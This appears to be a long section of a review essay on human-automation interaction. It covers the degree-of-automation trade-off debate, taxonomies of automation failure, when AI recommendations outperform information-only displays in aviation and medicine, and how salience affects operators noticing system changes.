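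For breakdowns, the critical boundary is a plausible hypothesis with very little evidence to support it. The case for preferring information to recommendations rests mainly on the separate experiments in which aids gave wrong advice. A better test would give one large group an aid that only diagnoses and another large group an aid that also recommends actions. Neither aid would carry out any actions, and the experimenters would then switch both off. Onnasch and colleagues advised keeping operators involved in both choosing and carrying out actions wherever taking over by hand is a serious concern. The evidence is somewhat better for keeping them involved in carrying out actions, at least for people who have only just learned the task.

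### Experiments with non-students

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning looked separately at the other four, because they doubted that results from laboratory tasks would hold in complex work:

| Experiment | Participants | Tau for routine performance | Tau for return-to-manual performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calhoun and colleagues (2009) | Military personnel new to the task | −.82 | Not measured |
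| Cummings and Mitchell (2007) | Military personnel with some relevant expertise | 0 | Not measured |
| Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) | Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 |
| Sarter and Schroeder (2001) | Airline pilots | +1 | Not measured |

The average for routine performance is close to zero in these four experiments, compared with +.66 in the other 12 that measured it. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the meta-analysis may help predict performance on simple tasks, but they see little evidence in it about complex ones.

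Their doubt is reasonable, but these four experiments are also poor evidence that the trade-off is absent in complex work. Calhoun and colleagues had six participants, and Cummings and Mitchell had three in each condition. In experiments that small, a real effect can easily fail to reach statistical significance, and the ranking method then records it as zero. Onnasch and colleagues found that expertise made no difference to the trade-off, but they could hardly have detected a difference with four experiments, only one of which involved a breakdown.

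### A test in a nuclear control room

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the trade-off on licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the operation of a whole plant. The data came from a 2002 experiment run for other purposes at the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway. Eight crews of three worked with a computerised procedure system, which helps operators follow written procedures. Each crew worked once by hand and once with each of three degrees of automation.

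Every scenario began with a routine test, about half an hour long, of the plant's pressure relief valves. One valve stuck open. The procedure system could not continue because the conditions for its next step were not met, and the crew was supposed to close a second valve to block the stuck one. A disturbance followed, such as a leak or the loss of a pump, and then the reactor shut down automatically. Both events brought the relief system into use again, so the crew had to block the stuck valve quickly to keep the plant from cooling too fast and losing coolant.

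By the trade-off, crews with more automation should have had less work and poorer situation awareness, and should have handled the stuck valve worse. Jamieson and Skraaning found no significant effect on workload or on performance during the failure, and situation awareness rose. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, had already presented the results in more detail:

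| Measure | Effect of more automation | Effect size (eta squared) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Response time | None detected | |
| Task performance | None detected | |
| Workload | None detected | |
| Situation awareness | Better | 0.30 |
| Operators' rating of cooperation with the automation | Worse | 0.41 |
| Operators' rating of out-of-the-loop difficulties | Worse | 0.20 |

The last two rows show that the operators felt less in touch with the more automated system, as the trade-off predicts, but their measured performance did not get worse.

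### Was it a proper test?

Four researchers who had worked on the trade-off, including three of the meta-analysis's four authors, replied the same year in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Wickens, Onnasch and their two colleagues welcomed a study of professionals but made five objections. Jamieson and Skraaning answered in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their conclusion. The argument continued in 2024.

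The most important objection is that the trade-off predicts what happens when the automation breaks down or gives wrong advice, but in this experiment a valve broke and the procedure system worked as designed. Wickens and colleagues point out that an aid that helps operators manage faults, and does not itself fail, might well help more when it does more. For example, if a drip line is blocked but the hospital's software is still running, a physician with better software may find the blockage sooner.

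The crew's experience was not quite so comfortable, because the procedure system stopped at the stuck valve and left them to deal with it. Real automation often fails this way, when it meets a situation it can't handle. But a system that stops at a visible obstacle is different from one that presents a wrong diagnosis as certain or suddenly becomes unavailable. The experiment is relevant to the first kind of failure and much less so to the other two, which the earlier experiments studied.

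Wickens and colleagues also doubt the measure of situation awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various process parameters had been, and the researchers compared the ratings with those of plant experts. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Someone with good general knowledge of the plant might also score well after losing track of events. Because operators gave their ratings afterward, they may have worked out what they had missed during the scenario.

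Jamieson and Skraaning reply that no measure of situation awareness is well validated for process control. They developed theirs from an earlier one that tracked whether operators looked at the important displays and had correlated with a more conventional test. They also think it unfair to demand a purer measure than that of the meta-analysis, which counted errors such as following wrong advice as signs of poor awareness. Their complaint about consistency is fair, but it doesn't show that their measure captured what operators knew when the valve stuck. The rise in awareness is therefore the least convincing part of the study. Such a rise would have a precedent, though, since Endsley and Kaber's students also understood the situation better under some of the more automated conditions.

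The operators' ratings are harder to interpret. Wickens and colleagues consider them the most directly relevant data and think Jamieson and Skraaning gave them too little weight. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that operators may have disliked the more automated procedures because the procedures were new, or because the operators distrusted automation in general. Both explanations are possible. People can also feel out of touch and still do the job, at least for the length of a simulator session, so the ratings are more a warning sign than a measurement of harm.

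With eight crews, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on performance. Jamieson and Skraaning concede that its statistical power may have been somewhat low. They added comparable data from two more scenarios, which by their calculation raised the power to 0.94, and again found no effect on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70). This makes a large effect in these scenarios unlikely, but it can't exclude a small one, because power is calculated for an effect of a particular size. A Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit "no effect" with how well they fit a specified effect, would give a clearer answer than another p value above .05.

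Repetition may have made the failures easier to handle. All the scenarios involved a stuck relief valve, so crews had reason to expect one after the first. Jamieson and Skraaning say that the solution was far from obvious and that performance varied widely, with some crews never finding the solution. This rules out the possibility that all crews did equally well, but they still weren't facing their first unexpected failure in years.

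The remaining objection is correct. Testing for a trade-off requires measuring both sides, and the experiment did not measure routine performance. Jamieson and Skraaning had entered a zero for the experiment under routine performance in their 2018 comparison with the meta-analysis, which is inconsistent with the later paper's statement that they had not measured it.

An earlier experiment that the same two researchers reanalysed did measure performance both when the automation worked and when it failed. Participants completed procedures more efficiently with automation while everything worked (p < .014), and the degree of automation had no detectable effect on failure performance, situation awareness or workload. Taken at face value, automation helped without making failures harder to handle. But most of the participants were engineers, they worked alone, and they didn't have to use the procedure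 system. Judging from the published statistics, there were only about six participants.

In a third study, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and plant experts searched the records for crews that had fallen out of the loop. They chose 17 probable cases for closer study, and Jamieson and Skraaning report that the expected loss of performance was absent. The study did not vary the degree of automation, so it can't show the effect of less automation.

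Part of the disagreement is over whether the trade-off is universal. Jamieson and Skraaning treat it as a prediction that should hold in any realistic test, while its defenders can treat it as a tendency that depends on the task, the displays and how busy people are. Results from eight crews can't refute a tendency, but a tendency of unknown size, with many exceptions, gives a designer little help in deciding whether a particular system needs less automation.

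Accidents are the other argument that the trade-off applies outside the laboratory. Of the 26 automation-related aviation accidents and incidents that Gawron lists, about 58% seem to have involved pilots who had lost situation awareness or were out of the loop, so this does happen to experienced professionals. But the list can't show that it happens more often with more automation, because it leaves out all the flights on which the automation worked or the crew recovered. Wickens and colleagues themselves call the application to complex work an open question, which seems more accurate than saying the evidence confirms or refutes it.

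### What counts as an automation failure

The argument over the stuck valve led Skraaning and Jamieson to look at the word "failure". In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) they argue that researchers have defined it either too narrowly or too broadly to test predictions about people. Under a narrow definition, only a fault in the automation itself counts, which excludes many aviation accidents. Under a broad one, anything the automation does unexpectedly is a failure, and two experiments on "automation failure" may have almost nothing in common. They propose three categories:

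| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elementary failure | Part of the automation stops working | The system loses power |
| Systemic failure | The automation runs, but gets bad data or meets a situation outside its design | A faulty sensor makes the software push an aircraft's nose down |
| Human-automation interaction breakdown | The design does not suit the people who use it | The system enters a mode that the crew can't see |

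A separate group covers slips and misconceptions by people and organisations, such as accidentally switching off the automation or failing to train its users.

These categories describe causes, so the same category can produce either wrong advice or a breakdown. For example, a faulty blood analyser is a systemic failure that may cause the software to give a physician wrong advice that looks normal, or to stop. Experimenters need to specify both the cause of a failure and what the operator sees, because a physician can investigate a suspicious analyser but can learn nothing from a randomly inserted fault.

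The journal published fifteen commentaries. Several commentators wanted a wider view of automation failure. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, places failures within systems of many people and many machines. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, discusses how the concept reaches its limits as the system's boundaries expand, and favours several definitions. Skraaning and Jamieson worry that if every bad outcome can count as an automation failure, nobody will be able to build an experiment around the term. They are probably right for experimental research, but an accident investigator would have good reason to define the term more broadly.

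Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, propose four classes based on how people and automation interact, to complement the original three. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that human factors specialists should mainly specify how the interface conveys the automation's state and behaviour, including when the automation performs as designed and an accident still follows. This would help a crew whatever the cause of the trouble, but a designer still has to know which failures the display must reveal.

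A review of driving experiments found that researchers have studied few kinds of failure. Of the 93 failure events that the reviewers could place in the taxonomy, 82 involved automation that entered an unexpected or hidden mode. Only two studies used a systemic failure. The review supports Skraaning and Jamieson's complaint about a lack of variety, but not their expectation that sudden, unexplained losses of function would dominate.

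Skraaning and Jamieson concede that they have no evidence that operators respond differently to the different categories of failure, which greatly limits the taxonomy's use as a guide to experiments. If a physician handles a missing diagnosis equally badly whether the cause is a power cut or a bad sensor, the distinction helps the engineer repair the system but doesn't help predict how the physician will respond. Skraaning and Jamieson have begun simulator experiments with nuclear operators to find out whether systemic failures cause people difficulty at all.

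## When a recommendation serves better than information

The preference for information comes from what happens when automation is wrong or breaks down. When it works, as it does most of the time, a recommendation can save time and prevent mistakes the operator would have made alone. Decision automation is well justified when the aid is more accurate than the person, when the operator has too little time to choose, or when errors do little harm.

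If hospital software picks the right antibiotic for 97% of patients, and physicians who see only the laboratory findings pick it for 90%, more patients get the wrong drug when the physicians choose. If the software only suggests which bed to clean next, a poor suggestion wastes a few minutes, and nobody gains much by studying the evidence first.

The conditions don't always point the same way, as in the earlier case of a stall close to the ground.

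### No time to choose

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, fixated on a target, or unconscious from the g-forces of a hard turn. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot fatalities to such crashes. In September 2014 the US Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which pulls the aircraft up without pilot input when it is about to hit the ground. Defence Blog reports that the system has an override.

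Air & Space Forces Magazine describes the first save by Auto GCAS, which pulled a pilot out of a steep strafing attack a split second before impact. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes another survivor, a trainee who had blacked out. No warning or recommendation could have helped the trainee.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 saves and 13 pilots. One of the jets presumably had two people on board. Both organisations helped develop the system, so an independent count would be better, but there isn't much room for exaggeration when an unconscious pilot is seconds from the ground. The tallies leave out needless activations and any crashes the system failed to prevent, so nobody can calculate an error rate from them.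 The laboratory's claim that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes is also a developer's estimate.

Under the FAA's rule for uncertain and risky decisions, a machine could at most suggest pulling up. Most of the reasoning behind that rule doesn't apply to Auto GCAS because the system acts so late. According to Air Combat Command, one of the system's design requirements is that it activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. By then the risk is extreme, but there is almost no uncertainty about what to do. A pilot who was going to pull up would normally have done so already, so the system rarely takes the decision away from the pilot. If it acted earlier, it would interfere with pilots who were flying low on purpose and give them good reason to override it.

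MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX also acted without asking the pilots, but it could do so when the aircraft was in no danger. A shortage of time justifies automatic action only if the machine can reliably detect that time has run out. The U.S. Air Force seems satisfied that Auto GCAS can. Its *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes continuing work to expand and upgrade the system, and the developers have built a similar one to prevent midair collisions.

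These saves are better evidence for automatic action than for advice, which is useful only to someone who is awake and has at least a few seconds to respond. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews three experiments on AI advice under milder time pressure, all with people who were not experts in the task. In one, by Swaroop and colleagues, people under time pressure answered faster if they saw the AI's recommendation before forming their own view, and were about as accurate as those who saw it afterwards. In another, by Rastogi and colleagues, people who had more time were more likely to adjust their answers far enough away from a wrong prediction. Time pressure is therefore a reason to give people a recommendation, but it also makes them less able to correct for a wrong one.

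### The break-even point

When there is time to choose, the better design depends on how often the aid is right. Suppose hospital software analyses laboratory results and either recommends an antibiotic or only lists the bacteria it has found and the drugs that they resist. In this invented example, physicians choose the wrong drug at these rates:

| | Software right | Software wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
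| With a recommendation | 2% | 60% |
| With information only | 5% | 30% |

If the software is right with probability *r*, the overall error rates are

recommendation: 0.02*r* + 0.60(1 − *r*)

information: 0.05*r* + 0.30(1 − *r*)

The recommendation leads to fewer errors than information when the software is right more than 90.9% of the time. It prevents 3 errors per 100 cases when the software is right and adds 30 per 100 when it is wrong, so at reliability *r* it is better when 0.03*r* > 0.30(1 − *r*), or *r* > 0.30/0.33. At 95% reliability, physicians err in 4.9% of cases with a recommendation and 6.25% with information. At 85% reliability, they err in 10.7% of cases with a recommendation and 8.75% with information.

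The hospital could also do without the software. If unaided physicians choose wrongly 10% of the time, the information display is worth having when the software is right more than 80% of the time, while the recommendation is worth having only above about 86%. At 85%, the information would still help, but the recommendation would be worse than no software.

So far, every error has counted the same. But a physician's mistake may be minor when the software is right, such as choosing the second-best drug, whereas wrong software may lead her to a drug that doesn't work at all. If errors made after wrong output count three times as much, the software has to be right more than 30 times as often as it is wrong, which raises the threshold to 96.8%. At 95% reliability, information is the better choice.

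The 60% may also rise as the software becomes more reliable and physicians check it less. In the worst case, they follow every wrong recommendation. The threshold is then 95.9% if all errors are equally serious and 98.6% if those after wrong output are three times as serious. Software that is right 99% of the time should therefore still recommend. This assumes that physicians with the information display go on catching as many mistakes as before, which favors the display because they may become complacent too. A designer would have to measure all four rates with the actual users, because the rates depend on the task and on how easily people can check the output.

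Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, used the same kind of reasoning to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Their criterion needs the rates of misses and false alarms for each, the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and the prior probability of a failure. If correct decisions cost nothing, these inputs give an expected cost of

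*P* × (miss rate) × (cost of a miss) + (1 − *P*) × (false alarm rate) × (cost of a false alarm),

where *P* is the probability of a failure.

Whether a person or a machine should detect failures depends partly on the prior probability of failure, which is easy to overlook. Suppose a nurse misses 10% of an infusion pump's failures and raises a false alarm on 1% of the shifts without a failure, while a machine misses 1% and raises a false alarm on 5%. Suppose also that a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm. If the pump fails on 1% of shifts, the expected harm per shift, measured in false alarms, is 0.11 for the nurse and 0.06 for the machine, so the machine should do the job. If the pump fails on only 0.1% of shifts, the figures are 0.02 and 0.05, so the nurse should do it, even though neither one's error rates have changed.

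### A general threshold for reliability

Measuring all this for every product takes a lot of work, so researchers have looked for a general rule. In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled experiments on imperfect diagnostic aids and concluded that people did worse with an aid than without one when its reliability was below about 70%. In a more rigorous analysis for the FAA, *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) estimated the threshold at 65% from 12 studies, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%.

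These thresholds compare having an aid with having none, so they don't show whether the aid should give information or a recommendation. In the antibiotic example, that choice depends on a much higher threshold. The confidence interval is also too wide to help a designer much if their aid is right 60% of the time. An average also doesn't show how widely the threshold varies between tasks. The icing aid, for example, would have had to be right about 83% of the time to make pilots safer.

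Rein and colleagues also faced the problem of how to count correct answers when they evaluated Conflict Probe, software that warns air traffic controllers up to 20 minutes ahead that two aircraft may come too close. In an invented example, the software examines 1,000 pairs of aircraft, of which 10 are in conflict, and flags eight of those 10 along with 12 harmless pairs. It classifies 98.6% of the pairs correctly, but most of that score comes from the 978 harmless pairs it ignored, many of which no controller would have worried about. Without those 978 pairs, it is right in only 8 of 22 cases, or 36%.

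The real software had the same ambiguity. It exceeded the 65% threshold when Rein and colleagues credited it for every pair it had correctly ignored, and fell short when they credited it for none. They thought a correct answer should count only to the extent that it gives the controller useful information. The share of alerts that were valid seemed a more meaningful measure for controllers, but the earlier studies did not provide a threshold for it.

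People can make poor use of an automated aid even when it is more accurate than they are. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants received an accurate aid's judgement together with an estimate of its certainty. Their results came close to those predicted by the least efficient models of how people combine information. Pairs of people working together combined their judgements much better.

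### AI that gives evidence instead of an answer

The same problem appears in experiments with AI. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results when the person alone was better than the AI alone, and to worsen them when the AI was better. The experiments ended in 2023, so the AI systems are now old, but people's difficulty in knowing when to overrule a machine has probably changed less than the systems have.

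In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposed that AI should help people examine several answers instead of justifying a single one. In this approach, which he calls evaluative AI, a diagnostic program might show a physician that diseases A and C are the most likely and let her look up the findings for and against each, rather than tell her that the patient has A. This is information automation, although the program still narrows the options by picking out A and C.

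Miller had consequential, infrequent decisions in mind and conceded that recommendations may work best for decisions made at scale. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice? (2025)* adds that weighing evidence takes more effort and that people may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation.

Some early results for giving people information without recommendations were encouraging. In 2022 Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina tested people on decisions about nutrition. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reports that in this test, people who saw the AI's explanation without its recommendation made better decisions and learned more. Learning matters when people might otherwise gradually lose skill. Zelun Tony Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied 32 professional pilots deciding where to divert a flight. Continuous information helped the pilots think beyond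 what the system had considered, but they decided faster when they also had recommendations.

"Recommendation" has a looser meaning in AI research than in the four-stage model. In most of the AI experiments, the machine recommends an answer to a question, such as whether an income is high or which disease a patient has. That would count as analysis in the four-stage model. These experiments therefore mostly compare giving people evidence with giving them a finished conclusion. They are relevant to how much thinking a machine should leave to people, but less relevant to choosing actions.

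The two main tests of evaluative AI in 2024 produced conflicting results. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) asked people to classify house prices as low, medium or high. People who received evidence for and against each possible answer were more accurate and relied on the AI less than people who received recommendations. They were also slightly more likely to reject the AI when it was right.

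Kornowicz found no such benefit. His 375 participants estimated the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income, given 20 facts about each, such as age and education. He scored the estimates with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the actual outcome (1 if the person earned more than the median, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25.

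| Help from the AI | Brier score | Average time per person judged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.200 | 41 s |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 s |
| Evidence, always shown | 0.185 | 56 s |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 s |
| Evidence, shown on request | 0.230 | 52 s |

The accuracy differences could be due to chance, so the good score for recommendations is only suggestive. The time differences were clearer, since all three groups with evidence took significantly longer than people who had no help or only a recommendation. Showing evidence on request is closest to what Miller proposed, but only 57 of the 91 people who could request it opened all of it.

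Several things could explain the disagreement with Le and colleagues. Their participants had only six facts about each house, and saw some evidence without asking for it. Kornowicz's AI was also hardly better than his participants. About 44% of those who worked without help beat it, so neither its recommendations nor its evidence could help participants much.

### A lower threshold for evidence

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for effects that measuring accuracy alone would miss. They showed 290 people in Britain sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present, a stand-in for identifying a suspect from scattered clues. Some people had no help. Others got a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, either on its own, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring alternatives. A final group could explore the evidence but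 got no recommendation.

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Benk and Miller then used signal detection theory, which separates how well people distinguish a real theme from a false one and how much evidence they demand before saying yes. The second quantity, the criterion, is zero for someone with no leaning either way and positive for someone who is reluctant to say yes. If *H* is the share of real themes a person accepts, *F* the share of false ones, and *Z* the function that converts a proportion into a standard normal score, the criterion is

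*c* = −0.5[*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)].

All three kinds of recommendation lowered the criterion, by 0.19 to 0.34 compared with no AI. Evidence without a recommendation did not change it significantly. Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, because people given recommendations accept a claim on less evidence even though their accuracy looks the same. People who knew more about the task were better at recognising themes but just as susceptible to the shift.

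Whether the shift is harmful depends on how bad each kind of error is. The baseline criterion was 1.16, so people were very reluctant to say yes, and the recommendations moved them only part of the way towards neutral. In a criminal investigation, accepting a match more readily could mean accusing more innocent people. In a screen for sepsis, where a missed case is much worse than a needless test, the same shift could save lives. A designer who wants the shift would do better to set a threshold openly than to get it as a side effect of the display.

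The experiment also gives a fairly good argument for recommendations when errors do little harm. People who got only a recommendation took 28.9 seconds per decision, while those who explored the evidence took 48.5 seconds. Over 1,000 decisions, that adds more than five hours of work with no measurable gain in accuracy. The extra 20 seconds are justified for an analyst identifying a suspect but probably not for someone sorting customer emails into folders, which fits Miller's concession about decisions at scale.

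### Right and wrong AI advice in medicine

Medicine has many recent experiments on AI advice, but few that compare it with AI findings alone. Most give every clinician the AI's answer, so they measure the harm that a wrong answer does without showing whether information would have done less. These are some of the results, with accuracy on the cases where the AI was right and on those where it was wrong:

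| Clinicians | What the AI supplied | AI right | AI wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced radiologists | Suggested category | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | Suggested category | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Radiology residents | Estimated risk of cancer | 84.0% | 67.3% |
| Trauma clinicians | Findings and a recommended treatment | 65% | 51% |

The figures for radiologists come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and used a standard scale to rate how suspicious each one looked. They saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, which they believed came from a new AI product but which the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Experience helped the radiologists resist the wrong suggestions,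 though even the most experienced got fewer than half of those cases right.

The residents' figures come from *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* and measure whether they chose the right next step for the patient. A risk estimate is information automation. A wrong estimate lowered the residents' accuracy by about 17 percentage points, whereas a wrong category lowered the radiologists' accuracy by 37 to 60 points.

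The two experiments don't establish that information does less harm than recommendations, because they used different clinicians, cases and measures of accuracy. Some of the residents' wrong estimates may also have been only slightly off. In one example, the AI rated a benign case as intermediate risk instead of low. The residents' results do show that wrong information alone can lead to wrong treatment, as it did in the space capsule.

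Comparing cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong can also exaggerate the effect of its advice, because the AI may be wrong on harder cases. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* has this problem. Physicians and medical students diagnosed 21 pictures of eardrums, first alone and then with simulated AI diagnoses, 18 of them correct. Their overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%. They did worse on the three pictures with wrong AI diagnoses, but they had already done so before seeing the advice. The gap then widened, so the advice probably did some harm, but it caused only part of the final gap. The experiment with residents largely avoids this problem by pairing correct and wrong estimates for the same kind of case.

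In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted X-ray images before and after seeing the AI's yes-or-no decision and a heatmap of the areas that had influenced it. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Students' accuracy rose by 13.0 points and fell by 9.6. If these effects didn't depend on how reliable the AI was, the feedback would improve accuracy overall as long as the AI was right more than about 26% of the time, or 42% for students.

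Those thresholds are far below the icing aid's 83%. One likely reason is that these readers had committed to a diagnosis before they saw the AI's, while the pilots had to act within moments of seeing the aid's output. This comparison showed the heatmap and the decision together, so we can't tell which of them helped.

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports the clearest medical case of an aid that was more accurate than its users. In 1,300 assessments of ear images, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and could then change their own. They corrected 384 errors and turned 46 correct diagnoses into wrong ones. When their first diagnosis differed from the AI's, they accepted the AI's 79% of the time. They were right in 96% of the cases where they accepted it and only 32% of those where they rejected it. Professors rejected the AI's diagnosis more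 often than junior doctors did, but they were also wrong in most of those cases.

For these images, a display that gave clinicians information but left the diagnosis to them would have had to be remarkably good to match the AI's recommendations. But the advice did not cause all the changes in diagnosis. In 33 of the 46 cases where a clinician abandoned a correct diagnosis, the AI had given that same diagnosis. People sometimes change their minds on a second look, which may also explain some of the 384 corrections.

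### A direct comparison in trauma care

Mastrianni and colleagues compared AI findings with AI recommendations in a study of 35 clinicians from six American health care organisations. The clinicians watched 12 simulated cases of badly injured children, based on real patients, and had to decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. A voice reported the findings as someone would in an emergency room, and the clinicians had 30 seconds after it finished to complete their answers.

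The clinicians had no AI in three cases. In three others, a display collected the findings as they came in and highlighted abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the display also gave risk predictions and recommendations once the voice had finished. A quarter of the recommendations were deliberately wrong, always on borderline questions.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% confidence interval |
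| --- | --- | --- |
| Information against no AI | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Information and recommendations against no AI | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Information and recommendations against information | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

Only the comparison between recommendations and no AI was statistically significant. The direct comparison between recommendations and information leaned towards recommendations, even though a quarter of them were wrong, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15).

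But the recommendations may not explain all of the higher accuracy. In those cases, the final answers that clinicians chose before any recommendation appeared were also more accurate, at 64% compared with 55% when clinicians had information alone. Part of this gap arises because the 64% excludes early answers that clinicians corrected after seeing a recommendation. But they made only 15 such corrections in response to correct recommendations, among more than 300 early answers, so these can't explain the whole gap. Chance or slightly easier cases may account for the rest.

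The recommendations changed few minds in either direction. Of the 203 decisions in which clinicians saw a correct recommendation, 132 ended with the right answer, and in 88 of those the clinician had already chosen it. Of the 71 in which they saw a wrong one, 36 still ended with the right answer, and in only two did a clinician switch from the right answer to the wrong one. Wrong suggestions did much less harm here than they did with the radiologists, probably because most of the trauma clinicians had made up their minds before seeing them. Twelve of the 35 clinicians said they ignored the recommendations altogether.

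The clinicians were divided about whether they wanted this kind of help. One emergency physician found it useful to stop and think when the AI disagreed, even if the AI was wrong. A surgeon found the disagreement unsettling, and several clinicians worried about legal trouble if they overruled the system. The clinicians had fewer concerns about the information display, although one resident pointed out that it could emphasise the wrong finding.

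In about a third of the decisions with a recommendation, the clinician had answered and moved on to the next case before the recommendation appeared. Showing it earlier would let more clinicians see it in time, but it would be based on fewer findings and so would be wrong more often. Clinicians would also see it before they had formed their own view.

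## Making the system's state noticeable

Operators must notice a diagnosis, recommendation or warning before they can use it. Designers therefore need to consider salience, which gets a signal noticed, separately from transparency, which helps operators understand the system.

A display can be noticeable but hard to understand. In September 2007 a warning light came on in an American Airlines MD-82 climbing out of St. Louis. According to *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017), the light meant that an engine's starter valve was stuck open, but the pilots were not sure how to interpret it and did not open the checklist for it. Moments later the engine fire alarm sounded, apparently surprising the first officer, who had not expected a stuck valve to cause a fire. A brighter light would not have helped the pilots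 interpret the warning. A display can also be clear but easy to miss, as when a hospital pump's screen explains why the drug has stopped flowing, but in small print that nobody reads.

### What should stand out

Endsley names the state of the automation, its modes and its boundary conditions as the things to make salient, and asks designers to support operators when control returns to them unexpectedly. The FAA also requires systems to make failures "unambiguously obvious". For the hospital pump, these requirements come to:

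- the active mode, such as whether the pump is following the physician's rate or the software's
- a change of mode, especially one that nobody on the ward ordered
- a limit that the pump is approaching, such as an empty drug reservoir
- a failure, or a decline in how well the pump is working
- the return of control to the nurse

Each additional mode gives operators something else to remember, so the FAA advises designers to keep the number of modes small. It also recommends clear labels for rarely used modes, such as "ENG OUT" for the function that deals with a failed engine.

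Warnings about limits and failures have to come early enough to be useful. The FAA says an early warning should allow for the time the operator needs to adjust to the extra work. If a nurse needs four minutes to fetch and prepare a new syringe, an alarm one minute before the old one runs out is too late.

Some failures remove a signal instead of adding one. A pump with no alarms can look the same as a pump whose monitoring software has crashed. For this reason, the FAA recommends that automation with long uneventful periods indicate that it is still monitoring.

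### Why operators miss changes

Christopher Wickens and his colleagues explain where people look with four factors, known by their initials as SEEV. Salience draws the eyes to a place, while the effort of moving them there holds them back. Expectancy is how likely the person thinks it is that something will change there, and value is how much it would matter. Roughly,

attention to a place = salience − effort + expectancy + value.

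*Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) defines value as the priority of a task multiplied by the relevance of the information to that task. A nurse will look often at a patient's blood pressure if it changes frequently and matters to the treatment. She may hardly look at the pump's mode if it has been the same all week. If the mode then changes, neither expectancy nor habit will make her look at it, so the signal itself has to attract her attention.

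An extension of the model predicts whether people will notice an event. It moves a simulated eye around a display and counts the event as missed if the eye does not reach it in time. It best fit the results of one experiment on cockpit displays with two fixations (brief stops of the eye) a second and a limit of 7.5 seconds, or 15 fixations.

The chance of missing a mode change depends heavily on how often the operator looks at the mode display. In a simplified calculation where each fixation has an independent probability *q* of landing on the display, the chance of missing a change over 15 fixations is (1 − *q*)¹⁵, or about 46% when *q* is 5% and 21% when *q* is 10%. Real fixations aren't independent, and a salient change attracts them, but the example shows that an operator can easily go several seconds without looking at a display they check regularly.

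Wickens and colleagues also pooled 35 studies in which pilots in realistic simulators faced rare events such as another aircraft on the runway. They compared how often pilots missed them:

| Comparison | First condition | Second condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Event outside the window or on a display inside the cockpit | 55% missed | 19% missed |
| Surprising outside event, with or without a "highway in the sky" display | 55% missed | 26% missed |
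| Outside event that was truly surprising or merely unexpected | 50% missed | 23% missed |

A truly surprising event might come on the last landing of an experiment in which nothing had gone wrong before, while an event was merely unexpected if, for example, another system had already failed. The miss rate was less than half as high when one problem had already occurred, which is further evidence that experiments with frequent failures make operators look more watchful than they are.

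The highway in the sky is a display that shows the planned route as a path for the pilot to follow. Pilots with this display missed about twice as many surprising events outside, presumably because it held their attention. Making one part of a cockpit more compelling can thus make everything else less noticeable.

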